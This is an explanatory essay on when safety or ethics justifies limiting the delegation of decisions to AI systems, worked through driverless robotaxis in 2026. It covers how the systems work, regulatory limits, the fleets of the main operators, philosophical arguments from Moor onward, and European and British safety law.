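# Delegating decisions to AI systems: when safety or ethics justifies a limit, judged on driverless cars

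## What a driverless car decides, and the ways its decisions can be limited

A driverless car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do all the driving within stated conditions, with no person watching the road. Engineers call this hardware and software an automated driving system. Driverless taxis, usually called robotaxis, carry paying passengers in cities in the United States, China and the Gulf, and their numbers grew quickly during 2026.

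Such a taxi is an example of delegation, in which people let a machine make and carry out decisions without approving each one. Software that sorts holiday photographs is another example, but a wrong choice on a road can injure someone who never agreed to the arrangement. Regulators, city governments and companies' own safety boards therefore have to settle whether to allow it and on what terms. A limit is any rule that narrows delegation. A car "decides" when its software selects one of several actions, which doesn't imply intention or understanding.

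### One short trip

Suppose a taxi is making a two-mile trip across town on a wet evening. A cyclist is riding ahead in the lane, a delivery van has stopped further on beside a solid centre line, and near the end of the trip something hits the front bumper. A human driver would make nearly every choice on this trip, subject to traffic law. In a driverless taxi, those choices are divided among several parties.

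| Decision | In an ordinary taxi | In a driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to drive at all in this weather | The driver | The company, through conditions it fixes in advance; software applies them on the day |
| Which route to take | The driver, often with a navigation app | Software, within the area that the company and the regulator have opened |
| How fast to go | The driver, under the legal limit | Software, under the legal limit and any lower ceiling that engineers set |
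| How much room to leave the cyclist | The driver, above any legal minimum | Software, using priorities that engineers set, above any legal minimum |
| Whether to cross the line to pass the van | The driver | Software, where engineers have allowed for it; sometimes a remote employee advises |
| Whether to give up and stop | The driver | Software, sometimes after a remote employee's advice |
| What to do after the bump | The driver, under a legal duty to stop | Software at first, then remote employees; the legal duties assume a person on the scene |

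Much of what appears in the right-hand column was decided in advance. Human drivers and software both choose how much room to leave a cyclist on the spot, but the software follows priorities that engineers set months earlier for every car in the fleet. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a manufacturer that programmed its driving automation to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph, against traffic law. The fault led to a recall under the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle-safety regulator. Human drivers often roll through stop signs too, but each makes that choice individually, whereas a few people at this company made it for every car at every junction.

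Koopman and Widen describe a crash that illustrates the last row of the table. A robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It braked hard and stopped, but the software then lost track of the pedestrian and chose to pull over to the side of the road, dragging the injured person under the car. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but a human driver who had just hit someone would hopefully get out and look before moving the car.

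### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering society, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 (none) to 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the system helps with steering, speed or both, while a human driver must watch the road and stays responsible. At level 3 the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At level 4, where robotaxis operate, the system also handles its own failures, so nobody has to be ready to take over, but it still drives only in certain conditions. A level 5 system would drive without those restrictions.

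Driver assistance and automation can look identical from outside the car. In private cars, a person must still supervise Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", according to Mesazhi's *Cybercab pa shofer, Tesla synon dërgesat e para para fundit të 2026*, so it counts as driver assistance despite its name. Tesla's robotaxis run in several cities with nobody in the driver's seat. Systems for private cars also far outnumber robotaxis. The Chinese developer WeRide had delivered more than 100,000 units of its system for passenger cars by the end of September 2026, compared with about 2,300 robotaxis a month later, according to WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). The company labels that passenger-car system "L2++/L3", but the plus signs are an industry habit and don't correspond to any SAE level.

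Engineers design a level 4 system to drive only under certain conditions, including particular roads, weather and speeds. They call these conditions the operational design domain. Aircraft also have operating limits, but a pilot decides whether to stay on the ground in a storm. Koopman and Widen point out that a car with no driver has nobody aboard to exercise that judgement. The system must therefore refuse trips outside its domain and respond safely when conditions change without warning, such as when fog comes down partway through a trip.

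When a driverless car cannot continue, it usually brings itself to a halt, which is called a fallback stop. Engineers call the resulting state a minimal risk condition, but stopping can create other risks. A car that stops to avoid a crash may block a fire engine, and San Francisco's emergency services have reported many such obstructions.

A hesitating car can also request human help. In remote assistance, a distant employee views the scene through the car's cameras and gives advice, for example that the van is parked and the car can go round it. The software can accept or reject this advice. In remote driving, the employee steers and brakes the car directly. A company that says "a human is in the loop" could mean either.

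### From sensor readings to a manoeuvre

In the classic design, software turns sensor readings into movement in three stages and repeats them many times a second. Perception takes data from cameras, radar and laser scanners and produces a list of objects with positions and speeds: cyclist, van, kerb. Prediction attaches several possible futures to each moving object, with a probability for each. Planning generates candidate paths for the car, scores them against those futures, and passes the best one to the steering and brakes. If $p_i$ is the probability of future $f_i$, and $C(\tau, f_i)$ is the cost of taking path $\tau$ should that future occur, the planner selects

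$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau} \sum_i p_i \, C(\tau, f_i)$$

The cost is the sum of penalties for things engineers want to avoid, such as collisions, broken traffic rules and delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting behind the stopped van has a penalty of 10 for delay. Passing it has a penalty of 3 for crossing the line, plus 20 for a 2% chance of hitting an oncoming cyclist (2% of 1,000). The total for passing is 23, so the car waits. If the predicted chance of a collision falls to 0.5%, the total for passing drops to 8 and the car passes. With the risk still at 2%, the car would also pass if engineers had set the penalty for delay at 30, even though conditions on the road were the same.

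A mistake early in the chain affects every later step. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus. Its sensors detected the rear half of the bus, but the system discarded that detection, tracked only the front half, and ran into the bus. The path it planned would presumably have been safe if the rear half had not been there.

Programmers once wrote much of a driverless car's behaviour as explicit rules, and a reviewer could find the line of code that made the car stop at a red light. Developers now train large parts of that behaviour by feeding examples to a neural network, a program whose output depends on a very large number of adjustable values. An automatic procedure changes the values until the outputs fit the examples. No single value corresponds to a rule such as "leave room for cyclists", and an inspector who read all the values would learn almost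 nothing about what the car will do at an unfamiliar junction.

Companies differ in how far they take this. Tesla uses an "end-to-end neural network" trained on video of human driving, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. A single network of this kind turns camera images into driving commands, which leaves engineers fewer intermediate results to examine. Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) describes a method in which pre-training supplies basic driving skill and reinforcement learning then improves it in simulation. The software repeatedly drives through varied simulated scenes and adjusts according to the results. Baidu claims that its own simulator can generate up to 100,000 km of driving a day, though this driving is useful only to the extent that the simulated streets resemble real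 ones.

Nobody can establish that a driverless car is safe by reading its software, so companies argue for its safety from evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in given conditions. The evidence can include simulations, track tests, road mileage and engineering analysis. UL 4600, a standard written for autonomous vehicles, relies heavily on safety cases, and Koopman and Widen observe that it leaves whoever writes the safety case to define "safe". Anyone judging a safety case should probably read that definition before the test results.

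### Kinds of limit, from mild to severe

The mildest limit reserves a particular choice for people and leaves the rest of the driving to the machine. The recall over rolling stops had this effect, because the cars kept driving but the manufacturer could no longer let them roll through stop signs. Another such limit would be a rule that a car that has struck a person may not move until a human has checked underneath it.

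Restrictions on place, time or number limit the cars more. When Baidu (2026) put its driverless cars on the Uber app in Dubai in August, it offered them only in parts of two districts, Umm Suqeim and Jumeirah. Hours can also be restricted. Tesla's Model Y robotaxis in Dallas have run round the clock with nobody in the driver's seat only since 11 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). In Guangzhou, approval to put a car model into trial service covers one area and a set number of vehicles, as an official there explains in Báo Mới's *Các hãng taxi tự lái Trung Quốc tăng số lượng phương tiện* (2026). Caps on numbers can also reduce the area served. Some Chinese cities open a wide area but issue few licence plates, and companies then shrink the area themselves, because passengers would otherwise wait too long and staff must be able to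 reach a stranded car within minutes. Operators and regulators usually loosen these restrictions in steps. Waymo, the largest American operator, took one such step within a single week in October, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*.

Requiring human supervision is a still stricter limit, because little is delegated if a person must watch every moment. Guangzhou let the carmaker XPeng carry trial passengers from late October 2026 with a safety employee in the driver's seat. A month later, XPeng said it had driven invited passengers with that seat empty. Waymo imposes a similar sequence on itself. It starts with a specialist behind the wheel, then leaves the driver's seat empty and carries only employees, then carries the public. On 8 July it announced that San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver would soon enter the employee stage.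 *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) reports that San Diego, Tampa and Denver had a commercial service by 1 September. The employee stage in those three cities therefore lasted less than eight weeks, which is too short by itself to expose rare failures, although the same software had been tested for months elsewhere.

Regulators can also withdraw or freeze permission. After Baidu's robotaxis stopped in the middle of Wuhan's roads on 31 March 2026, the company suspended its service across the city. About four months later, it restarted only in outlying districts, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). China meanwhile paused new robotaxi authorisations for several months, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Fleets already on the road elsewhere in the country kept operating, and some grew, so the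 freeze mainly affected new models and new permits.

A ban is the strictest limit. If a legislature requires a licensed human driver in every moving car, driving can't be delegated to software, however good it becomes, whereas a company that has lost a permit can fix the fault and apply again. How much driving a limit covers matters as much as the kind of limit. A California ban in November 2026, for example, covered freeways but not city streets. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country.

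### Driverless services in late 2026

Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had roughly 4,000 cars in October, according to *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026). The article cites a Semafor report, based on unnamed sources, that Waymo plans to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. Earlier in the year, Waymo reported more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* (UA.News), which counts 15 markets. Other recent counts are 13 areas or 14 cities. Waymo used freeways in only five of the 13 areas before it paused freeway operations in November, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

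Waymo says its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. Nearly half the miles there are driven without a passenger. People on the street share the road with those empty cars too, so the number of rides understates how much driverless traffic they are exposed to.

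Tesla began its robotaxi service in June 2025. By late 2026 the service ran in several Texas cities and, according to Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock Rises As Cybercabs Overtake Model Ys*, parts of Florida. In September 2026 Tesla introduced the Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA is examining the vehicle's certification. Public Cybercab rides reached a second city, Dallas, on 19 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

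Waymo has driven far more miles than Tesla, although Tesla has overtaken it on the Texas register of automated vehicles, with 1,507 cars to 1,321 in mid-November. A registered car is allowed to carry riders but may not be doing so. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports Tesla's claim to have passed one million unsupervised miles by 3 September. By 18 October, Tesla had logged 608,130 miles without a safety monitor in Dallas and more than that in Austin, for a total of at least 1.2 million. Waymo's total is still more than two hundred times as large, so there is far more experience from which to judge its cars.

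Amazon's Zoox also builds a vehicle without driver's controls. In August 2026, NHTSA granted it the first exemption of its kind, allowing it to operate that vehicle in Las Vegas and charge for rides, according to the L.A. Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe*.

Baidu's Apollo Go is China's largest robotaxi service. In its third-quarter results, Baidu (2026) reported a presence in 30 cities and more than 390 million "autonomous kilometres" by the end of October. The 30 cities include London and Hong Kong, where the cars are still being tested, and the distance includes driving with a safety employee aboard. In August, Baidu reported that 240 million kilometres (about 150 million miles) of the 350 million driven by then were fully driverless.

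Pony AI had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September 2026, nearly double the 1,446 it had in March. Its connected service area in Guangzhou covered more than 1,000 square kilometres. WeRide had more than 2,300 robotaxis at the end of October, about 600 of them in the Middle East. In its overseas markets, WeRide supplies the driving technology and remote support, while local partners pay for the fleet and handle the rest of the operation. The engineers who set a car's priorities and the people who dispatch it may therefore work for different companies.

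## Ask whether the decision should stay with people however well machines perform

A city deciding whether to admit a robotaxi service will hear many objections. Some would no longer apply if the cars drove better, but others would remain even if the cars never hit anyone. The city should separate the two kinds before looking at accident figures, because the figures can't resolve the second kind.

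In *The Moral Argument(s) against Driverless Cars*, Neil Jordan examines the complaints of a San Francisco group that disables driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The group objects to crashes, congestion, surveillance, poor access for disabled passengers, and traffic laws that assume a driver whom the police can fine. Jordan calls these arguments "time-limited" because a change in technology, law or company conduct could answer each of them. But only the complaint about crashes depends on how well the cars drive. A perfectly safe taxi could still film everyone on the pavement, and a city that objects to this needs a data rule, which it could write today.

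Other objections concern who ought to decide. Perhaps a machine lacks something that decisions about human lives require, such as an understanding of what death means. Or perhaps people lose something valuable when they stop deciding. We can test how strong these claims are with a small case in which a pedestrian steps off the kerb a short way ahead and the car has to brake.

### Moor's case for judging machines by results

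The American philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, reached a mostly permissive answer. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can make decisions, because it can examine the available actions, evaluate them and select one.
2. How well it makes a given kind of decision is a matter of fact, and people can gather evidence about it.
3. For most kinds of decision, nobody yet knows whether computers will match or exceed people.
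4. Whether to use a competent computer depends on whether doing so serves our basic goals and values better than leaving the decision to a person.
5. There are no further goals by which to judge the basic ones.
6. We want computers to work for our ends, so they should never decide what our basic goals and values are, or how to rank them.

Moor cites Arthur Samuel's early draughts program as evidence that computers make decisions. The program looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions and adjusted its scoring with experience, which is broadly how the planner in a driverless car works. Moor also argues that deciding doesn't require consciousness, since people make complex choices in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. He rejects the objection that people merely use computers to carry out their own decisions, replying that a president still makes decisions even though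 voters use the president to make them.

Moor argued that neither the optimists nor the skeptics about machine competence had the evidence for their views. The artificial-intelligence researchers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in the visible future". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that further significant progress was extremely unlikely. Moor added that machines should be compared with people, who have limits too.

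He had two kinds of evidence in mind: a record of results and the reasons given for particular decisions. When standards are clear, the record is enough, so a bettor who keeps picking winning horses doesn't have to explain how. When standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays, nobody can count the correct answers, so the reasons matter more. MYCIN, a 1970s program that recommended antibiotics, could show which rules had led to its advice, and experts in a preliminary evaluation found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

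Braking for a pedestrian is near the clear end, because the car either hits her or doesn't. Moor also thought that a good enough record could establish a program's competence without anyone inspecting the program. That suits driverless cars, whose neural networks are hard to inspect. But he warned that a program with a good general record may contain hidden bugs, and that "the computer says so" should carry no weight until someone has tested the computer rigorously. He imagined a company announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer had only worked out which 20% of the staff had the least seniority.

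Moor then rejects three maxims that would keep decisions with people. One is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. He grants that a computer telling people which shoe to put on first would make life worse, but if a computer's diagnoses saved many lives, a patient's or doctor's wish to decide would not outweigh saving them. Another is that computers should never make decisions that people make better. Some work is so dangerous or tedious that it is better to spare people from it, even if computers do it a little less competently.

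The remaining maxim is that computers should never make decisions that people can't override. Moor's counterexample is a car driven by a computer. He imagines that human drivers kill tens of thousands of people, computers kill far fewer, and the accident rate rises sharply whenever people override the computer. Moor thinks there would then be a persuasive moral case for removing the override. This was a thought experiment in 1979, but Tesla's Cybercab and Amazon's Zoox now carry passengers in vehicles with no steering wheel.

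Moor's one prohibition, against letting machines choose ultimate aims, rests partly on the same trust in evidence. Tests can show whether a machine achieves an aim, but not whether an ultimate aim is right, because there is nothing further to test it against. People can't test their ultimate aims either, so the prohibition also needs the premise that people want machines to serve human ends. Moor expected it to restrict computers very little, since people rarely change their basic values. It doesn't restrict braking, because the car in the example isn't deciding whether pedestrians' lives matter.

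### Values already inside the software

In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, Deborah Johnson (2025) argues that values can't be reserved for people, as Moor proposed, because they are intertwined with computer decision-making. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson describes how values enter algorithms. According to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Review of “Algorithmic bias”*, she holds that developers make value judgements when they decide what an algorithm is for, what counts as success, what counts as a mistake and which data matter.

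A variation on the braking case makes the difficulty concrete. The pedestrian is now standing at the kerb, looking at her phone, and the software estimates a probability $p$ that she will step out. Let $H$ be the harm of hitting her and $B$ the cost of a hard stop, which jolts the passengers and may cause a collision from behind. If those are the only two options, the car should brake when

$$pH > B, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{B}{H}$$

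Suppose $p$ is 0.5%. If engineers treat a collision as 100 times as bad as a hard stop, the threshold is 1% and the car carries on. If they treat it as 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1% and the car brakes. Extra braking has risks too. Sparrow and Howard (2017) report in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that most collisions in early trials happened when driverless vehicles stopped where human drivers did not expect them to.

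The ratio of $H$ to $B$ sets how much one person's safety counts against other people's comfort and time. Moor wanted people to decide the "priorities" among values as well as the values themselves, so by his rule people should set this ratio. If engineers type it in, people have chosen it, though the pedestrian had no say. If a neural network learned it from recordings of human driving, nobody chose it. Johnson is right that a rule against machines "choosing values" would be hard to apply to such a car.

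However, her objection doesn't give the pedestrian a reason to prefer a human driver. Human drivers also have a ratio, which they never state and probably couldn't. A regulator can at least test the car a thousand times with a simulated pedestrian at the kerb, count how often it slows, and order a change. Moor's rule becomes workable if it allows some calculations to involve values but reserves for people the authority to discover and revise the trade-off.

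### Understanding, and acting for the right reasons

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued for a much stricter limit in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In a passage that Moor quotes, he allows that computers might sometimes reach correct decisions in a courtroom or a psychiatrist's office, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". He thought computers would always be alien to human concerns, so giving them such work was wrong however well they performed.

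Moor replies that an outsider who lacks information may still be competent. A visiting doctor may treat people in a community better than any of its members can, and a computer may choose antibiotics well even though it never catches an infection. He also complains that Weizenbaum never explains whether the unacceptable "bases" are the machine's internal workings or the reasons it could give.

For the pedestrian, Moor's reply seems decisive. She needs the car to stop, and she gains nothing if it shares her fear. Weizenbaum's own examples are harder to dismiss. A defendant may want a correct ruling and also want to be heard by someone who knows what it is to lose a job or a child. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* argues more generally that a computer's moral decisions are troubling because they differ in nature from a person's, even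 if they are no worse. A being that has never felt pain has only a superficial grasp of why torture is wrong. This argument assumes that computers aren't conscious, and would lose its force if someone built one that was.

The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser raised a related objection to autonomous weapons in 2015. They offered two arguments meant to hold however much the technology improved. One is that moral judgement doesn't reduce to a complete list of rules, and a computer can follow only rules. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a post on the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that machine learning, which developers of driverless cars already use, may make such a list unnecessary.

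Their other argument would apply even if machines imitated human judgement perfectly. In a passage that Dombrovszki (2021) quotes in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, they describe a sociopathic soldier who takes no pleasure in killing. He obeys the laws of war and attacks only legitimate targets, but he never sees the harm he does as a reason not to do it. Purves and his co-authors hold that anyone troubled by sending him to war should be equally troubled by sending a machine, which can't act for moral reasons either.

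Critics have answered by comparing results. A hypothetical example in Philosophical Disquisitions compares a conscientious soldier who picks a wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that does so 5% of the time. Over 100 attacks, choosing the soldier for his better reasons would mean 15 more wrong targets. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) adds that real soldiers don't reliably act for the right reasons, and concludes that a machine that can't act for the wrong reasons may be morally preferable.

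The objection looks weaker still on the road. An emergency stop is close to a reflex, and a driver who has time to think may brake to protect her insurance record, which keeps the pedestrian just as safe. Purves and his co-authors themselves distinguish cars from weapons, because cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely make lethal decisions. Dombrovszki finds this unpersuasive. He argues that a just army also uses weapons to protect people, and that nobody has said how many lethal decisions a machine may make before their number matters.

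He has a point about frequency, but the difference in purpose is more substantial than he allows, since a weapon kills when it works as intended and a car kills when something has gone wrong. Purves and his co-authors add that they would not be greatly troubled if their argument did rule out driverless cars. But they treat the right-reasons objection as a strong reason that other reasons can outweigh, and saving enough lives would be an obvious candidate. A city therefore can't settle the matter on this objection alone without looking at the cars' safety. The objection may carry more weight in the rare crash where every available path endangers somebody.

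### The argument against human drivers

Moor's thought about overrides can lead to the more radical conclusion that people should eventually stop driving. Sparrow and Howard hold that it is wrong to sell driverless cars while they are less safe than human drivers. They think that once the cars are safer for third parties, such as pedestrians and people in other vehicles, human driving becomes wrong, the moral equivalent of a drunk robot driving, and the law should forbid it.

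Their case depends on the difference between risking one's own life and risking someone else's. They take laws against drunk driving, and growing support for laws on passive smoking, as signs that the public resents unnecessary risks imposed by others. At present a driver can say that the trip was worth making and that no safer way was as convenient. Drivers would lose that defence if a safer car could make the same trip just as conveniently.

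Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a small share of drivers cause most road deaths, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver and still more dangerous than most drivers. Forcing careful drivers to use one would raise their risk for the benefit of others. Sparrow and Howard expect engineers to close this gap quickly, and think governments should in any case base the decision on the total number of lives saved.

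Sparrow and Howard also expect a gradual change, because people keep cars for about a decade. A likely law would require new cars to have no manual option, or would forbid people to drive manually any car that can drive itself. Their prediction that the public will support such a law seems optimistic, because the public has never demanded devices that prevent speeding, which would save lives too. Sparrow and Howard explain that speed limiters take something away from drivers, whereas automation gives them something. But a ban on manual driving would surely feel like a loss as well.

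Bhargava and Berkey think the comparison with drunkenness needs a fuller argument, which they give in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They assume that driverless cars have become as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, are as useful for the trips people make, and are less dangerous to others. They then appeal to the principle that if two means serve an end equally well at a similar cost, nobody may choose the one that imposes a significantly higher risk of death or injury on other people.

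To defend this principle, they argue that drunk driving is wrong because it puts others at extra risk that the driver could avoid with modest inconvenience, for instance by waiting or finding a sober friend to drive. People accept the duty to avoid that risk despite the inconvenience. Switching to an equally cheap and useful driverless car would be even less inconvenient, so refusing would be harder to excuse.

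The two cases differ in scale, as Bhargava and Berkey acknowledge. They would count even a 5% or 10% increase in risk as significant when it falls on a large population. To use invented numbers, suppose a driver covers 10,000 miles a year and drivers kill one other person per 200 million miles. Her yearly chance of killing somebody is then 1 in 20,000, and a car that is 10% safer lowers it by 1 in 200,000. That change is tiny for one driver, but among 200 million such drivers it would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. So when the safety gain is small, the argument supports a public rule better than it supports blaming individual drivers.

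The argument also applies to less of today's driving than its conclusion might suggest, because Bhargava and Berkey have in mind cars at SAE level 5, and current robotaxis are only at level 4. But they judge each trip by the alternatives open to that traveller, so a similar argument could still apply to someone in a district well served by robotaxis, provided a robotaxi is safer than driving and costs no more. They oppose an immediate ban on driving because many people could not afford to replace their cars. They would start with tax credits or buybacks. Once their conditions held, they would allow a ban on making and selling new manual cars, which they compare to compulsory vaccination.

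One argument against banning human driving appeals to liberty. Bhargava and Berkey accept that people may endanger themselves, so they would still allow human driving on private roads and race tracks. But liberty is a poor defence for endangering pedestrians. The argument is stronger when it concerns freedom of movement, because the owner of an ordinary car can set off at any hour without an operator's consent, while a robotaxi company decides where its cars go and whom they carry. Automation also gives more freedom to people who are too old, too young or too disabled to drive. Allowing both kinds of car therefore protects more of these freedoms than banning either.

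Another reply, which Jordan takes from Matthew Crawford's book *Why We Drive*, is that people who give up driving lose a skill that is part of a flourishing life. Driving calls for judgement, including the ability to negotiate with strangers through small social cues. Jordan compares it with poetry, which schoolchildren have no reason to stop writing even if software writes better poems than they do.

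Unlike a child writing a bad poem, a bad driver can injure other people. Bhargava and Berkey consider the lost pleasure of driving a modest loss, and note that nobody excuses drunk drivers because they enjoyed the drink. Their race tracks would preserve the pleasure of handling a car, but not the daily negotiation with strangers, which Crawford values but which also puts those strangers at risk. The loss of skill might reasonably count against a ban on human driving if driverless cars turned out to be only slightly safer, but it is hard to see it outweighing thousands of lives.

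Crawford's further worry, that people would come to depend on a few technology companies, may be the most practical of these replies. Laws can restrict how a company uses passengers' data, but they can't get a stalled fleet moving. When Baidu's robotaxis stopped on Wuhan's roads in March 2026, most of the other vehicles in the city still had drivers. A city that had banned human driving would have had far fewer ways to keep people moving. The risk of such a failure is a good reason to keep some manual vehicles or several independent operators, but a much weaker reason to keep driverless taxis out, as long as passengers remain free to travel some other way.

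### Braking compared with pretrial release

Evidence about safety has been mostly enough to decide the braking case, but it isn't enough for some other decisions. After an arrest, a court may have to decide whether to release the defendant until trial or hold him in jail, and some American courts consult software that scores the risk of releasing him. The calculation resembles the one for the pedestrian at the kerb. If $p$ is the chance that he commits a serious offence while free, $H$ the harm of that offence and $D$ the harm of detaining him, a court that weighed only harms would detain him when $p > D/H$.

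Suppose two judges accept the software's estimate that $p$ is 20%. One thinks the offence would be ten times as bad as the detention, so her threshold is 10% and she detains him. The other thinks it would be twice as bad, so his threshold is 50% and he releases him. Better predictions would not resolve their disagreement about how the two harms compare. A third judge might refuse to make this calculation because she thinks it wrong to jail a person for something he hasn't done.

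People also disagree about how much worse a collision is than a needless stop, but nearly everyone thinks it is far worse. Once the pedestrian is in the road, any reasonable weighting of the two leads to braking. In pretrial release, people weigh the possible errors differently enough to reach different decisions in ordinary cases.

*Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018) discusses a related tool, HART, which police in Durham, England, used to predict whether people in custody would reoffend. It judges such systems on accuracy, fairness and equality before the law, transparency and accountability, and privacy and free expression. A court cannot work out from accuracy figures alone how much accuracy to give up for equality. The paper also argues that algorithms able to damage human rights deserve much closer regulation than those that process objects. Driverless cars are hard to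 place in either group, because their software processes pedestrians as objects with a position and a speed, but its mistakes can kill them.

From this contrast, and from Moor's account of evidence, it is possible to work out when evidence can settle whether to delegate a decision.

Before delegating a decision, people must agree on its aim, at least closely enough that their remaining differences seldom change the answer. If they don't, a legislature or another body with the authority to do so must settle the aim first. People may still delegate the rest. For example, a regulator could set how cautious cars must be near a kerb and leave the braking to software.

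People must also be able to observe the outcomes. Serious road injuries usually leave police or hospital records. But a jailed defendant can't commit the offence that the software predicted, so nobody learns whether the prediction was right. When outcomes stay hidden, the machine's reasons need closer scrutiny, as Moor advises for fuzzy standards.

A claim that a machine does better than people requires a fair comparison of the two doing the same job. Human drivers and driverless cars can at least cover the same streets at the same hours. Judges and risk scores are harder to compare, because the judge hears arguments that the score leaves out, and because results exist only for the defendants she released, who differ from those she detained.

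The last condition is that people can correct errors. Nobody can correct a death, so for driving this has to mean that someone notices the error and stops it from recurring. Crashes are easy to notice, and a company can change its software or halt its whole fleet, although the same central control can spread a bad update to every car. A detained defendant can appeal, but the court can't learn from a mistaken detention, because the record of a man who would have stayed out of trouble looks the same as that of a dangerous one. Where errors are hard to detect or slow to fix, a small trial is easier to defend than a large service.

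### What European law reserves for people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), lawyers generally read this as a prohibition, with exceptions, that applies to recruitment software that rejects candidates without human involvement. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene.

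The word "solely" limits what the article covers. *The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025) observes that much automated decision-making supplements human judgement and so appears to fall outside the prohibition. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it held that an automated credit score can itself count as a decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The article mostly leaves the decision to the machine, under human supervision. But for some systems that identify people at a distance from their faces or other bodily features, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone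 acts on it.

Neither article fits driving well. Article 22 might help a customer whom a robotaxi company's software had barred from the service, but a human review after a car has failed to brake comes too late to protect a pedestrian. The AI Act leaves road vehicles mostly to the EU's separate law on vehicle approval. Under that law, the European Commission must take requirements such as Article 14 into account when it writes rules for AI in cars. Requiring a person to approve each stop would make the pedestrian less safe, because a car at 30 mph travels nearly seven metres in each half-second of waiting.

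## Set the safety standard the machine must meet

A city that allows software to drive must also set a safety standard for it. "Safer than a human" doesn't specify which humans, which harms, or whether fewer injuries inside the car can make up for more injuries outside it. Lawmakers and engineers use three standards, and the same car can pass one and fail another.

### The standards and their legal wording

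Positive risk balance is the condition that automation causes less total harm than the human driving it replaces. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, a panel of 14 experts appointed by the federal transport ministry, adopted it in 2017. Under the second of its 20 rules, licensing automated systems is "not justifiable unless it promises to produce at least a diminution in harm" compared with human driving. The words "at least" make this a minimum, so a regulator may demand more. The word "promises" is important because the regulator has to decide before the cars have driven far enough to prove much.

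Engineers define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, a definition that comes from ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. Koopman and Widen quote the standard's definition of unreasonable risk as risk judged "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Manufacturers list the hazards, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and reduce each until none seems unreasonable. The standard doesn't require them to add up the remaining risks, so a car with a thousand tolerable hazards could pass even if the total risk was intolerable. The definition also doesn't mention human drivers.

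European Union law judges automated vehicles against human drivers. Regulation 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, treats the overall risk to occupants and other road users as unreasonable when it is "increased compared to a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated*, found the same definition in UN Regulation 157, an earlier rule for level 3 systems. They point out that neither text defines "risk" or "safety", although both use the words throughout.

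These texts use the careful and competent driver standard, which requires a machine to drive at least as safely as a careful, competent human, not merely an average one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 pairs this standard with a positive risk balance by requiring the government to write safety principles with two aims. The safety of authorised vehicles should be "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers", and road safety in Great Britain should be "better as a result of the use of authorised automated vehicles".

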